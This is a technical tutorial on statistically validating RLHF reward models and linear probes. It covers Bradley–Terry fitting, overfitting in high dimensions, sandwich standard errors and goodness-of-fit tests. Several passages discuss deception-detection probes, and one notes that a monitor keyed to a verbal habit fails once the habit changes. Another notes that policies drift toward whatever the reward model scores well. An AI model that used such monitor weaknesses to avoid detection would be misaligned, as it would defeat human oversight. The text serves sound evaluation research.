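# Statistical validation of reward models and probes

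## Reward models, probes and the claims made for them

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Its developers fit it to comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, picks the better of two responses. A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts some property from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes at an internal layer while it processes an input. Both are predictive models of a kind that statisticians have long studied. Somebody collects labelled examples, chooses a mathematical form, and uses a computer to search for the parameters that best match the labels.

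In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model supplies the training signal for a second model, the policy, which learns to produce responses that score well. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents, and some try to detect deception with them. In both cases, the labels differ from the intended quantity, which is the thing people care about. A developer wants to measure the quality of a response but has a record of which response a labeler picked. A researcher wants to know whether a network represents a statement as false but has a list of statements that somebody marked true or false. Most statistical checks compare the reward model or probe only with the labels.

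### Fitting a reward model

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the labeler preferred and the response $y_l$ that the labeler rejected. The usual way to turn such choices into scores goes back to a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern version from it. Every item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ can be any number, gives

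$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

In a chess league every player can have a parameter of their own, because every player plays many games. Most responses from a language model turn up in the data for one prompt and never again, so developers let a network produce the scores. They take a language model and attach a small linear layer that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the parameters to minimise the average of

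$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the comparisons, which amounts to making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. A pair in which the preferred response leads by one point adds 0.31 to the sum. If the preferred response trails by one point the pair adds 1.31, and if it trails by three points, 3.05. Confident mistakes cost the most.

This is essentially logistic regression. Suppose the last layer computes $r = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ stands for the network's final activations. The score difference is then $w\cdot(h_w-h_l)$. The constant $b$ cancels, and $w$ acts as the coefficients in a logistic regression without an intercept, with differences in activations as its inputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Böckenholt (1988) with this reformulation, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes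 reward-model training in the same terms. Reward-model training differs from ordinary logistic regression in that developers usually train the network that produces $h$ along with $w$, and one network has to score every prompt and response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* points out that large-sample theory for deep networks does not carry over directly to this setting.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the data OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfit in a single pass, learning accidents of the training data. Keeping all the pairs from a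 prompt together in one training step solved the problem.

The researchers split the labelers into five groups and tested each reward model on the group left out of its training. The models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of those labelers' choices, against 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training set. A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labelers agree with one another, which was 72.6 ± 1.5%. If labelers split 84 to 16 on every comparison, two independent labelers would agree about 73% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority choice would match a labeler's choice 84% of the time.

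### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave part of the reward undetermined, however many of them a developer collects. Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and define a new reward $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) &= r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)\\ &= r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2). \end{aligned}$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so the two rewards predict the same preference for every pair and have the same loss on every dataset. The zero level for each prompt is therefore arbitrary. The fitted network's level comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training, and no comparison in the data is evidence for or against it.

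Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt does not change which response is best, so it is harmless when training a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that two rewards that differ only by such a bonus lead to the same optimal policy under the standard RLHF objective. But the bonus can differ between prompts, which causes problems when somebody compares scores across prompts or discards every response scoring below zero. A poem that scores 4 need not be better than a piece of code that scores 1. If the data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the comparison across domains is, as *ResponseRank* (2025) puts it, not grounded.

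A single reward model score is not a probability. Lambert describes the model's output in use as the relative likelihood that a text is the chosen one, but this description is fair only when there is a second response to compare the text with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to get a confidence from a single score.

Developers set the zero by convention. The InstructGPT team added a constant so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. Because the constant moves every score by the same amount, the levels of different prompts remain as arbitrary relative to each other as before. Changing the scale, by contrast, changes the predictions. If every score doubles, a lead of one point becomes a lead of two, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The distance between two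 scores for the same prompt is therefore meaningful, provided the Bradley–Terry form holds.

### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. At each layer of an image classifier, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the image's class from the activations, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, a guarantee that does not hold for reward models in which the whole network is trained.

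For a yes-or-no property such as "this statement is false", the probe is a logistic regression on the activations $h$:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an input lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on deception detection, uses activations from the residual stream at layer 20 of a language model. (The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and is unrelated to the statistical residuals below.) The researchers averaged the activations over all the words or word-pieces of a response except the last five, rescaled each activation to mean zero and unit variance, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

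When the target is a number, researchers use ridge regression. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) they ran names, such as those of places, through Llama-2 models and saved the activations at the end of each name. With $n$ names and $d$ activations per name this gives an $n\times d$ matrix $A$, and the targets $Y$ hold latitude and longitude, or a date. The probe's weights are

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^{\top}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y.$$

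The first term is ordinary least squares, and the second penalises large weights. Some such penalty is almost unavoidable, because with fewer examples than activations an unpenalised probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, and even a fairly small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer. Researchers commonly choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the probe on part of the training data, score it on the rest, repeat with different parts held out, and keep the value that scores best. It is good practice to keep held-out data out of every other fitting step too. In its cross-validated analyses, for example, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) computed even the rescaling of the activations from training data alone.

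A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible probe would find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Five terms from statistics

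Suppose a probe labels 100 new statements as true or false, half of them really are true, and it gets 60 right.

- A residual is the observed value minus the predicted one: if the probe gives a true statement (coded 1) a probability of 0.7, the residual is 0.3.
- A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if somebody repeated the study on fresh samples of the same size; for 60 right out of 100 it is about 4.9 percentage points.
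- A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%; here it runs from about 50% to 70%.
- A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption, often that only chance is at work, were true; a coin would get 60 or more right with probability 0.028.
- AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance; if two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement wins in three of the four pairings and the AUROC is 0.75.

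Some papers use "±" after a figure to give one standard error, and others use it to give half the width of a 95% interval, which is about two standard errors.

### Five things that "it works" can mean

When people say that a reward model or a probe works, they may have any of these claims in mind.

1. It predicts held-out labels: labels from the same source as the training data that nobody used to fit or choose the model.
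2. Its probabilities match frequencies. Of the cases to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out positive.
3. Its mathematical form is right, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship.
4. It responds to the intended quantity and not to a correlate of it. For a probe there is a further part to this claim, that the network itself computes and uses what the probe reads.
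5. It goes on doing so where people use it.

Claim 1 is the easiest to check, and the scores can be very high. *One Probe* fitted a separate deception probe to each of ten datasets and tested it on a held-out fifth of the same dataset. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This is strong evidence for claim 1 but little evidence about claim 5, because each probe was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

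Either of claims 1 and 2 can be true without the other. Tripling every score of a reward model doesn't change which response it picks in each pair, but it raises a predicted probability of 73% to 95%, and at most one of those figures can match the observed frequency. A reward model that scored all responses equally would give every pair 50%. If the order within each pair were random, those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell better responses from worse ones.

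Claim 3 concerns the formula's assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several for Bradley–Terry, including that there are no ties and that preferences are transitive, and statisticians can test some of these against data. But the formula can describe labelers' choices exactly and the reward can still be wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the case of labelers who fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose response A is better by 0.5 points, but B has the more familiar format, which the labelers value at a full point. They will pick B about 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that adds quality and familiarity into one score matches their choice rates exactly and ranks B above A. Claim 3 holds but claim 4 fails, and more comparisons from the same labelers would only confirm the wrong ranking.

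For probes, most of the dispute is over the second half of claim 4. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the difficulty to how researchers build them. They train the network once, for its own task, and then train the probe separately on its activations, so we can't tell from the probe's accuracy what the network does next. Alain and Bengio had already made the related point that no layer can hold more information about the input than the input itself did. If a probe detects a lion in the activations, that cannot mean the network added the information about the lion. It does show, more modestly, that the network has put the information into a form that a linear classifier can read.

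Accuracy also doesn't single out a direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), researchers tried to distinguish three ways a language model fails on medical tasks. Directions taken from probe weights gave 51.2% accuracy, and a differently oriented set of directions gave 51.5%, compared with 34.6% for a random control. Both sets carry some signal, but their accuracies don't show which set, if either, the network relies on.

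Claim 5 can be true even if claim 4 is false, because a correlate is enough if it holds up in deployment. For example, a monitor that detects deception through a verbal habit works for as long as the habit lasts. A reward model that relies on a correlate is less likely to keep working, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of response that were rare or absent when labelers made their comparisons. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, one reason the standard RLHF objective penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point is to keep it near the data on which the reward model is accurate.

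## What least-squares theory assumes and which assumptions learned models break

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. If the data meet a handful of conditions, statisticians know exactly how far its estimates tend to fall from the true values. Probes and reward models break several of these conditions. Logistic regression software prints standard errors and p-values for them that look just like the least-squares ones, but they can't be assumed to mean the same thing.

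The classical model for $n$ observations is

$$y_i = x_i\cdot\beta+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $x_i$ lists the $p$ features of observation $i$ (for a probe, the activations), $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. With the features stacked in a matrix $X$, the estimate is $\hat\beta=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$. Each condition buys something different:

- **Linear mean.** The errors average zero at every value of the features. This makes $\hat\beta$ unbiased, meaning that over repeated samples it averages to $\beta$.
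- **Uncorrelated errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$.** The covariance of $\hat\beta$ is then $\sigma^2(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$, from which the usual standard errors come. The Gauss–Markov theorem adds that no other unbiased estimator that is linear in $y$ has a smaller variance.
- **Independent, normal errors.** With these, t-tests and F-tests are exact at any sample size. The Gauss–Markov theorem does not need them.
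- **More observations than parameters.** Otherwise $X^{\top}X$ has no inverse and many coefficient vectors fit equally well. Precise estimates usually take far more observations than parameters.
- **A model fixed in advance.** If the analyst picked the features after looking at $y$, the p-values belong to a procedure that nobody followed.

The Gauss–Markov theorem covers only unbiased estimators, so it excludes ridge regression, the usual choice for probes with numerical targets. Suppose the least-squares estimate of a single coefficient has variance 1, and a ridge penalty of $\lambda=1$ halves the estimate. The variance falls to 0.25. If the true coefficient is 1, the squared bias is also 0.25, so the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the true coefficient is 3, the squared bias is 2.25 and the mean squared error rises to 2.5. The standard error reflects only the variance, so it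 falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

### Labels with two values

A label coded 0 or 1 that is positive with probability $\pi$ has variance $\pi(1-\pi)$. This is 0.25 when $\pi=0.5$ and 0.0475 when $\pi=0.95$, so the variances are unequal whenever some cases are clearer than others. The errors also can't be normal, because for a given case they take only two values. A straight line also describes a probability poorly, because it eventually goes below 0 or above 1.

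These failures are total but easy to repair. Logistic regression keeps its predictions between 0 and 1 and has the right variance built into its likelihood. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data pin down the coefficients, takes the place of $X^{\top}X/\sigma^2$:

$$I=\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

For a reward model with a fixed network underneath, $x_i$ is the difference between the two responses' activations. A comparison that the model rates 50–50 gets a weight of 0.25, and one where it scores one response three points higher gets 0.045. For the same difference in activations, the 50–50 comparison is over five times as informative.

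If the number of features stays fixed as the number of examples grows, $\hat\beta$ becomes approximately normal with covariance $I^{-1}$. Under the same conditions, twice the drop in log-likelihood from removing $k$ irrelevant features approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom (Wilks' theorem). These approximations replace the exact t and F tests, and they need many examples per feature.

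A probe for latitude doesn't have the problem of two-valued labels, but its errors may still have unequal variance if the network encodes the locations of famous cities more precisely than those of obscure villages. Errors can also be correlated. The 36 pairs from one InstructGPT ranking are not independent observations, and standard errors calculated as if they were independent are usually too small.

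### When the formula is only an approximation

Under misspecification there are no true coefficients to find, yet the estimates still settle down as data accumulate. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, describe what least squares settles on. It is the best linear approximation in the population,

$$\beta^{*}=\arg\min_{\beta} E\big[(Y-\beta\cdot X)^2\big]=E[XX^{\top}]^{-1}E[XY],$$

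and it exists whether or not the true relationship is a line.

This target depends on where the features lie. Suppose $y=x^2$ with no noise. The best line has slope 1 if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 if $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two researchers who sampled these different ranges would estimate different slopes, and more data would only make each more confident in their own estimate. Even within one range, different samples of ten points give different lines, so the estimated slope has sampling error even though $y$ has no noise.

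The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If the dataset has no comparisons of A with C, the best fit puts A 0.85 points above B and B 0.85 above C. It then predicts that labelers will choose A over C 84% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time.

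Standard errors can be made valid for such a target. The econometrician Halbert White proposed what statisticians now call the sandwich estimator:

$$\hat V=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i r_i^2\,x_i x_i^{\top}\Big)(X^{\top}X)^{-1},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual. White's best-known paper on it, from 1980, dealt with errors of unequal variance. Buja and colleagues stress a less widely read result from the same year, that the formula also remains valid in large samples when the true mean is not linear. White's 1982 work extended the approach to maximum likelihood. For logistic regression, $I^{-1}$ takes the place of the two outer factors, and the middle becomes $\sum_i (y_i-\pi_i)^2x_ix_i^{\top}$. When the model is right, $(y_i-\pi_i)^2$ averages $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, so the middle is about equal to $I$ and the whole expression reduces to the classical $I^{-1}$.

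In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) extend the argument from least squares to regression in general. They also show that sandwich standard errors are a limiting case of a bootstrap that resamples whole observations, features and label together, and refits the model to each sample.

The sandwich correction can be large, and it can raise or lower a standard error. In a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, from research on homelessness, the share of industrial land had a classical standard error of 0.321 and a sandwich standard error of 0.592. The correction reduced its t-value from 2.82, which is clearly significant, to 1.53, which is not. For median income, the standard error fell from 0.187 to 0.108. Bootstrap standard errors were close to the sandwich ones for both variables.

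The sandwich estimator does not change the quantity being estimated. In the cyclic example, with a million independent comparisons split evenly between A–B and B–C, the standard error on A's 1.69-point lead over C is about 0.004. The resulting confidence interval is accurate for the best approximation on that mix of pairs, but useless for determining whether labelers prefer A to C.

The sandwich estimator also fails when the model has many parameters. If the model fits every training target exactly, every residual is zero, so the estimated standard error of every coefficient is zero.

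### When activations rival or outnumber examples

Probes can easily produce such exact fits. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, and a probe is fitted to 5,000 examples whose numerical targets are pure noise. After subtracting their mean, the targets form a vector that points in a random direction in 4,999 dimensions. The activations span 4,096 of those dimensions, and least squares reproduces the part of the vector that lies in them. On average that part accounts for 4,096/4,999 of the squared length, so the expected $R^2$ on the training data is 0.82. On new examples, if the activations are normally distributed, the probe's mean squared error is about 5.5 times the variance of the targets, which is far worse than always guessing the average.

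Adjusted $R^2$, a standard correction for the number of features, is $1-(1-R^2)(n-1)/(n-p-1)$. Here it reduces 0.82 to zero. It doesn't apply when there are more features than examples, because the denominator is then negative.

Yes-or-no labels are even easier to fit. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an intercept has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and 1,000 examples give only 1,000 equations to satisfy. If the examples are in general position, meaning that they have no coincidental linear dependencies, the equations have a solution for every possible labelling, including a random one.

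Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many examples it takes before this stops. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Dividing the number of separable labellings by the $2^N$ possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $N=2d$, this probability is exactly one half. The intercept adds one dimension, so for 4,096 activations $d=4{,}097$, and random labels are separable half the time at 8,194 examples. The probability falls sharply, from above 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. Correlations between activations don't change the count as long as the points stay in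 general position.

A reward model with a frozen network and a trainable final layer has no effective intercept, so its halfway point is 8,192 independent comparisons. If the developer trains the whole network, the model has far more adjustable parameters, and Cover's count for a single linear layer no longer limits what it can memorise.

Cover also called a new point ambiguous if one perfect separator of the training set puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. When there are no more training examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. If a probe is trained on 1,000 examples with 4,096 activations each, its answers on new statements therefore depend partly on what determined the choice of separator, such as a penalty on large weights.

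Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable labels has no solution. Suppose every training example is on the correct side with a margin of 1, so the average loss is 0.31. Doubling all the weights reduces the loss to 0.13, and doubling them again reduces it to 0.02. The loss approaches zero as the weights go to infinity, so the reported coefficients depend on when the software stopped.

*The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the limit on $p/n$ below which the estimate exists when features are normally distributed. With balanced, random labels the limit is 0.5, which agrees with Cover. The limit falls towards zero as the features become more predictive, so a property that the network encodes strongly takes more examples to estimate without a penalty. Unbalanced labels also lower the limit. If 90% of labels are positive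 and the features carry no information about them, the limit is 0.255, and a probe on 4,096 activations needs about 16,000 examples for its coefficients to be finite. In simulations with 4,000 observations at this imbalance, the estimate always existed when $p/n$ was below 0.24 and never existed when it was above 0.28.

### Biased coefficients and false positives

An estimate's standard errors can be wrong even when there are enough examples for the estimate to exist. Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, or five observations per feature, in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*. The logistic model was correct, the features were independent and normal, and the true log-odds had a variance of 5. The only classical requirement the simulation did not meet was having many observations per feature.

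The estimated coefficients were about 1.5 times too large, which pushed predictions towards 0 and 1 across the whole range. That inflation alone turns true log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%, into log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. In a second simulation with the same dimensions, the coefficients of irrelevant features had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by classical theory. Tests at the 5% level rejected 10.77% of true null hypotheses. The distortion was worse for stricter tests. Those at the 0.01% level rejected 0.136%, nearly fourteen times too many. At that rate, testing each of 4,096 irrelevant activations at the 0.01% level would produce between five and six false discoveries on average, compared with fewer than one at the nominal rate.

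Textbooks often recommend ten observations per feature, but in the same framework the coefficients are still 17% too large at that ratio. Older results that Sur and Candès cite use stricter conditions, guaranteeing the chi-squared approximation when $p^{1.5}/n$ goes to zero and the normal approximation when $p^2/n$ does. For 4,096 activations, $p^{1.5}$ is about 262,000 and $p^2$ is about 16.8 million. These conditions describe a limit and don't set a minimum sample size, but few probe datasets have anywhere near 16.8 million examples.

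Correcting for this requires estimating only one unknown, the signal strength, which together with $p/n$ determines the inflation, the true spread and the factor by which to rescale the chi-squared distribution. Sur and Candès propose estimating it by drawing smaller and smaller subsets of the data until the labels become separable, because the subset size at which this happens also depends on signal strength. With 8,000 observations, 800 features and the correct rescaling, tests at the 5% level rejected 5.01% of true nulls. The theory assumes independent normal features. Its predictions also held in a simulation with independent features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic data do, but a network's activations are usually correlated.

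Most probes have a ridge penalty, which changes the problem. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, analysed it under similar assumptions. Each estimated coefficient behaves approximately like

$$\hat\beta_j\approx \alpha\beta_j+\sigma Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise. Without a penalty, $\alpha$ is above 1. As the penalty grows, both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ fall, and some intermediate penalty minimises the mean squared error. The penalised fit can recover the coefficients even where the ordinary estimate does not exist.

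This helps prediction but complicates inference, because the reported coefficient is an estimate of $\alpha\beta_j$ rather than $\beta_j$, and $\alpha$ depends on the penalty, the signal strength and the ratio of examples to features. Confidence intervals built from a ridge probe's weights and classical standard errors are therefore centred in the wrong place and usually have the wrong width. Dividing by $\alpha$ would recentre them, but this requires knowing $\alpha$, and the formula treats the penalty as fixed in advance, whereas probe-builders normally choose it by cross-validation.

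Statisticians are still working on the unpenalised case. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (August 2026) deals with likelihood ratios, and *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (August 2026) deals with the accuracy of maximum likelihood, again for normally distributed features. Probe-builders most need inference for a penalised fit to correlated activations, which is not the topic of either paper.

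### Perfect fits that predict well or badly

Cover's count shows that a perfect training score on 1,000 examples with 4,096 activations is no evidence that the probe found anything. A perfect score also doesn't imply that the probe has overfitted and will predict badly.

When many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, a common choice is the one with the smallest norm, which is also the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. Hastie and colleagues study its error in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). In the simplest case the features are independent with equal variance, the signal has variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on new cases, over and above the unavoidable noise, is then approximately

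$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p}\ \ (n>p),\qquad s^2\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2 n}{p-n}\ \ (n<p).$$

With fewer examples than features, the fit recovers only the part of the signal that lies in the $n$ directions spanned by the examples, which explains the term in $s^2$. The other term comes from fitting noise, and it grows sharply as $n$ approaches $p$ from either side. The middle column of this table shows the error the formulas give for 4,096 features, signal variance 5 and noise variance 1. The last column shows the corresponding error with the best ridge penalty.

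| Training examples | Exact fit to training data? | Extra error, no penalty | Extra error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | yes | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4,000 | yes | 41.8 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | no | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 20,000 | no | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Guessing the average every time would give an extra error of 5. The unpenalised fit to 1,000 examples is slightly better than that, but the fit to 4,000 is more than eight times worse, even though both match their training data perfectly. This rise and second fall in the error is called double descent, and it appears whether one varies the number of examples or features. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak.

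None of those exact fits predicts very well, because the signal is spread over all 4,096 directions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2019) describes when an exact fit to noisy data can predict nearly as well as the best possible predictor. Roughly, the signal must lie in a few directions along which the features vary a lot, and the directions of small variance must far outnumber the training examples. The fit then absorbs the noise through tiny adjustments along thousands of unimportant directions. A new example has little in common with any one training example along those directions, so the adjustments mostly cancel in its prediction.

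A probe on one layer has limited room to fit noise without adding much error. With 1,000 examples and about 4,000 spare directions of equal variance, fitting the noise adds error of around a quarter to a third of the noise variance. With 100,000 spare directions, it would add about 1%. The probe has even less room if the variance of the activations is concentrated in fewer directions.

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that in linear regression with squared loss, when the true mean is not linear, the minimum-norm exact fit generally doesn't converge to the best linear predictor, however much data there is. Benign overfitting therefore generally fails under this kind of misspecification. A probe's developer rarely has grounds to think that the relationship between activations and target is exactly linear, so the theory's most favourable cases may not be the usual ones.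 Error on held-out data remains informative in every case, because its formula doesn't involve how closely the model fits the training data.

### Choices made after seeing the labels

Classical p-values require a model that was fixed in advance, but researchers try probes with several layers, text positions and penalties. Suppose a 32-layer network contains nothing relevant and somebody tests a probe at every layer at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least one layer would come out significant 81% of the time. The figure is lower in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but it stays above 5%.

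Splitting the data fixes this. The researcher chooses the layer and the penalty on one part and tests the chosen probe once on another. This leaves a smaller sample for each step.

When a reward model is fully trained, the labels determine the final layer's weights $w$ and also influence the activations $h$ that those weights multiply. A standard error for $w$ that treats $h$ as fixed therefore omits the uncertainty in $h$. A developer could freeze the rest of the trained network and refit the final layer on new comparisons. The standard errors would then be correct for those activations, if there were enough comparisons to estimate 4,096 or more weights, but they still wouldn't measure how much the activations might have differed with another training set.

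### Parameters that the data cannot identify

Training the whole network also breaks a basic assumption of linear regression, that different parameter values give different predictions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls a model identifiable if this holds, and regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means that the data are informative about every direction in parameter space. A linear probe on fixed activations is regular when there are enough examples and no activation is an exact linear combination of the others. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular, meaning not regular.

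Classical standard errors require inverting the Fisher information matrix, which can be impossible even for a network with one weight in each of two layers. Let $y=abx+\varepsilon$ be such a network, and suppose that $x$ has no effect on $y$. Then any weights with $a=0$ or $b=0$ describe the truth. At $a=0$, changing $b$ doesn't change the predictions, so the Fisher information about $b$ is zero and the matrix has no inverse. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) states more generally that no normal distribution can approximate the likelihood near such points.

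Chi-squared tests fail as well. The data depend on $a$ and $b$ only through their product, so the likelihood-ratio statistic for "no effect" has one degree of freedom. Counting parameters gives two degrees of freedom and a 5% cut-off of 5.99, which rejects a true null hypothesis only 1.4% of the time. In other models, the test rejects too often. Suppose we test $a=0$ in the model $y=a\tanh(bx)+\varepsilon$, using the cut-off for one parameter. When $a$ is zero, fitting can still choose whichever $b$ gives the curve that best matches the noise. The statistic is therefore the maximum over all those curves and exceeds the cut-off too often.

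The arbitrary constant in a reward model's final layer is a trivial case of the problem, and developers can drop it, but the earlier layers have no fix that simple.

Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models replaces the parameter count with a learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the definition of "nearly" tightens. The coefficient is $d/2$ in a regular model with $d$ parameters. In a singular model it can be much smaller, and it is at most $d/2$ if some setting of the parameters reproduces the truth. For the model $abx$ with no true effect, it is $1/2$ rather than $d/2 = 1$. This helps explain how a network with many parameters can behave statistically like a much smaller model.

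The theory is mainly Bayesian and concerns prediction, so it does not give a p-value for an individual weight. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* describes a formula, valid even for singular models, that relates a model's expected loss on new data to cross-validation and an information criterion. The data can determine a model's predictions well without determining its parameters. Researchers can therefore test whether a larger reward model is better than a smaller one by comparing their losses on held-out comparisons, without a chi-squared test on the extra weights.

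## Goodness-of-fit tests and what passing one shows

Comparing held-out losses shows which of two reward models predicts better, but both may have the wrong form. Goodness-of-fit tests check claim 3, that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relationship. The analyst assumes the model is right, measures how far the data depart from its predictions, and rejects the model if the p-value for that departure is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

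Pearson's chi-squared test is the classic goodness-of-fit test. Suppose a reward model predicts that labelers prefer A to B 70% of the time, and 200 labelers compare the two. The model predicts 140 votes for A, with a standard deviation of 6.5. If A gets only 120, the gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, or 9.5 when squared. Pearson's statistic is the sum of these squared gaps over all pairs. When the model is right and every pair has many labels, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus the number of fitted parameters. The deviance test works similarly, but its statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that matches every observed rate exactly and the fitted model.

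### One label per pair

A typical preference dataset has only one label for each pair. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) notes that both tests perform poorly when there are few observations for each combination of features.

An extreme case is a reward model that scores all responses equally and so gives every pair 50%. Each pair then adds $0.5^2/0.25=1$ to Pearson's statistic, whichever response the labeler picks. With 1,000 pairs the statistic is exactly 1,000, about what a correct model should produce, so the model passes even if the labelers picked the longer response every time. The deviance test rejects the same model even if the labelers chose at random, because each pair adds $2\log 2$, for a total of 1,386, and the 5% cut-off for 1,000 degrees of freedom is about 1,075.

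For a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood without a penalty, the deviance with one label per case simplifies to

$$D=-2\sum_i\big[\hat\pi_i\log\hat\pi_i+(1-\hat\pi_i)\log(1-\hat\pi_i)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the fitted probability. The labels have dropped out, except through their effect on the fit. What remains measures how confident the predictions are. If every fitted probability is 5% or 95%, the deviance for 1,000 pairs is about 397, and the model passes easily.

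When each pair has only one label, no test can detect some errors in a reward model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives its preferred response 70% in every pair. If 70% of labelers agree with it on each pair, its probabilities are exactly right. If labelers are instead unanimous on every pair but side with the model on only 70% of the pairs, and nothing in the features indicates which ones, its probabilities are wrong on every pair. With one label per pair, both cases produce the same distribution of data. A second label for each pair would soon distinguish them.

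### Grouping similar predictions

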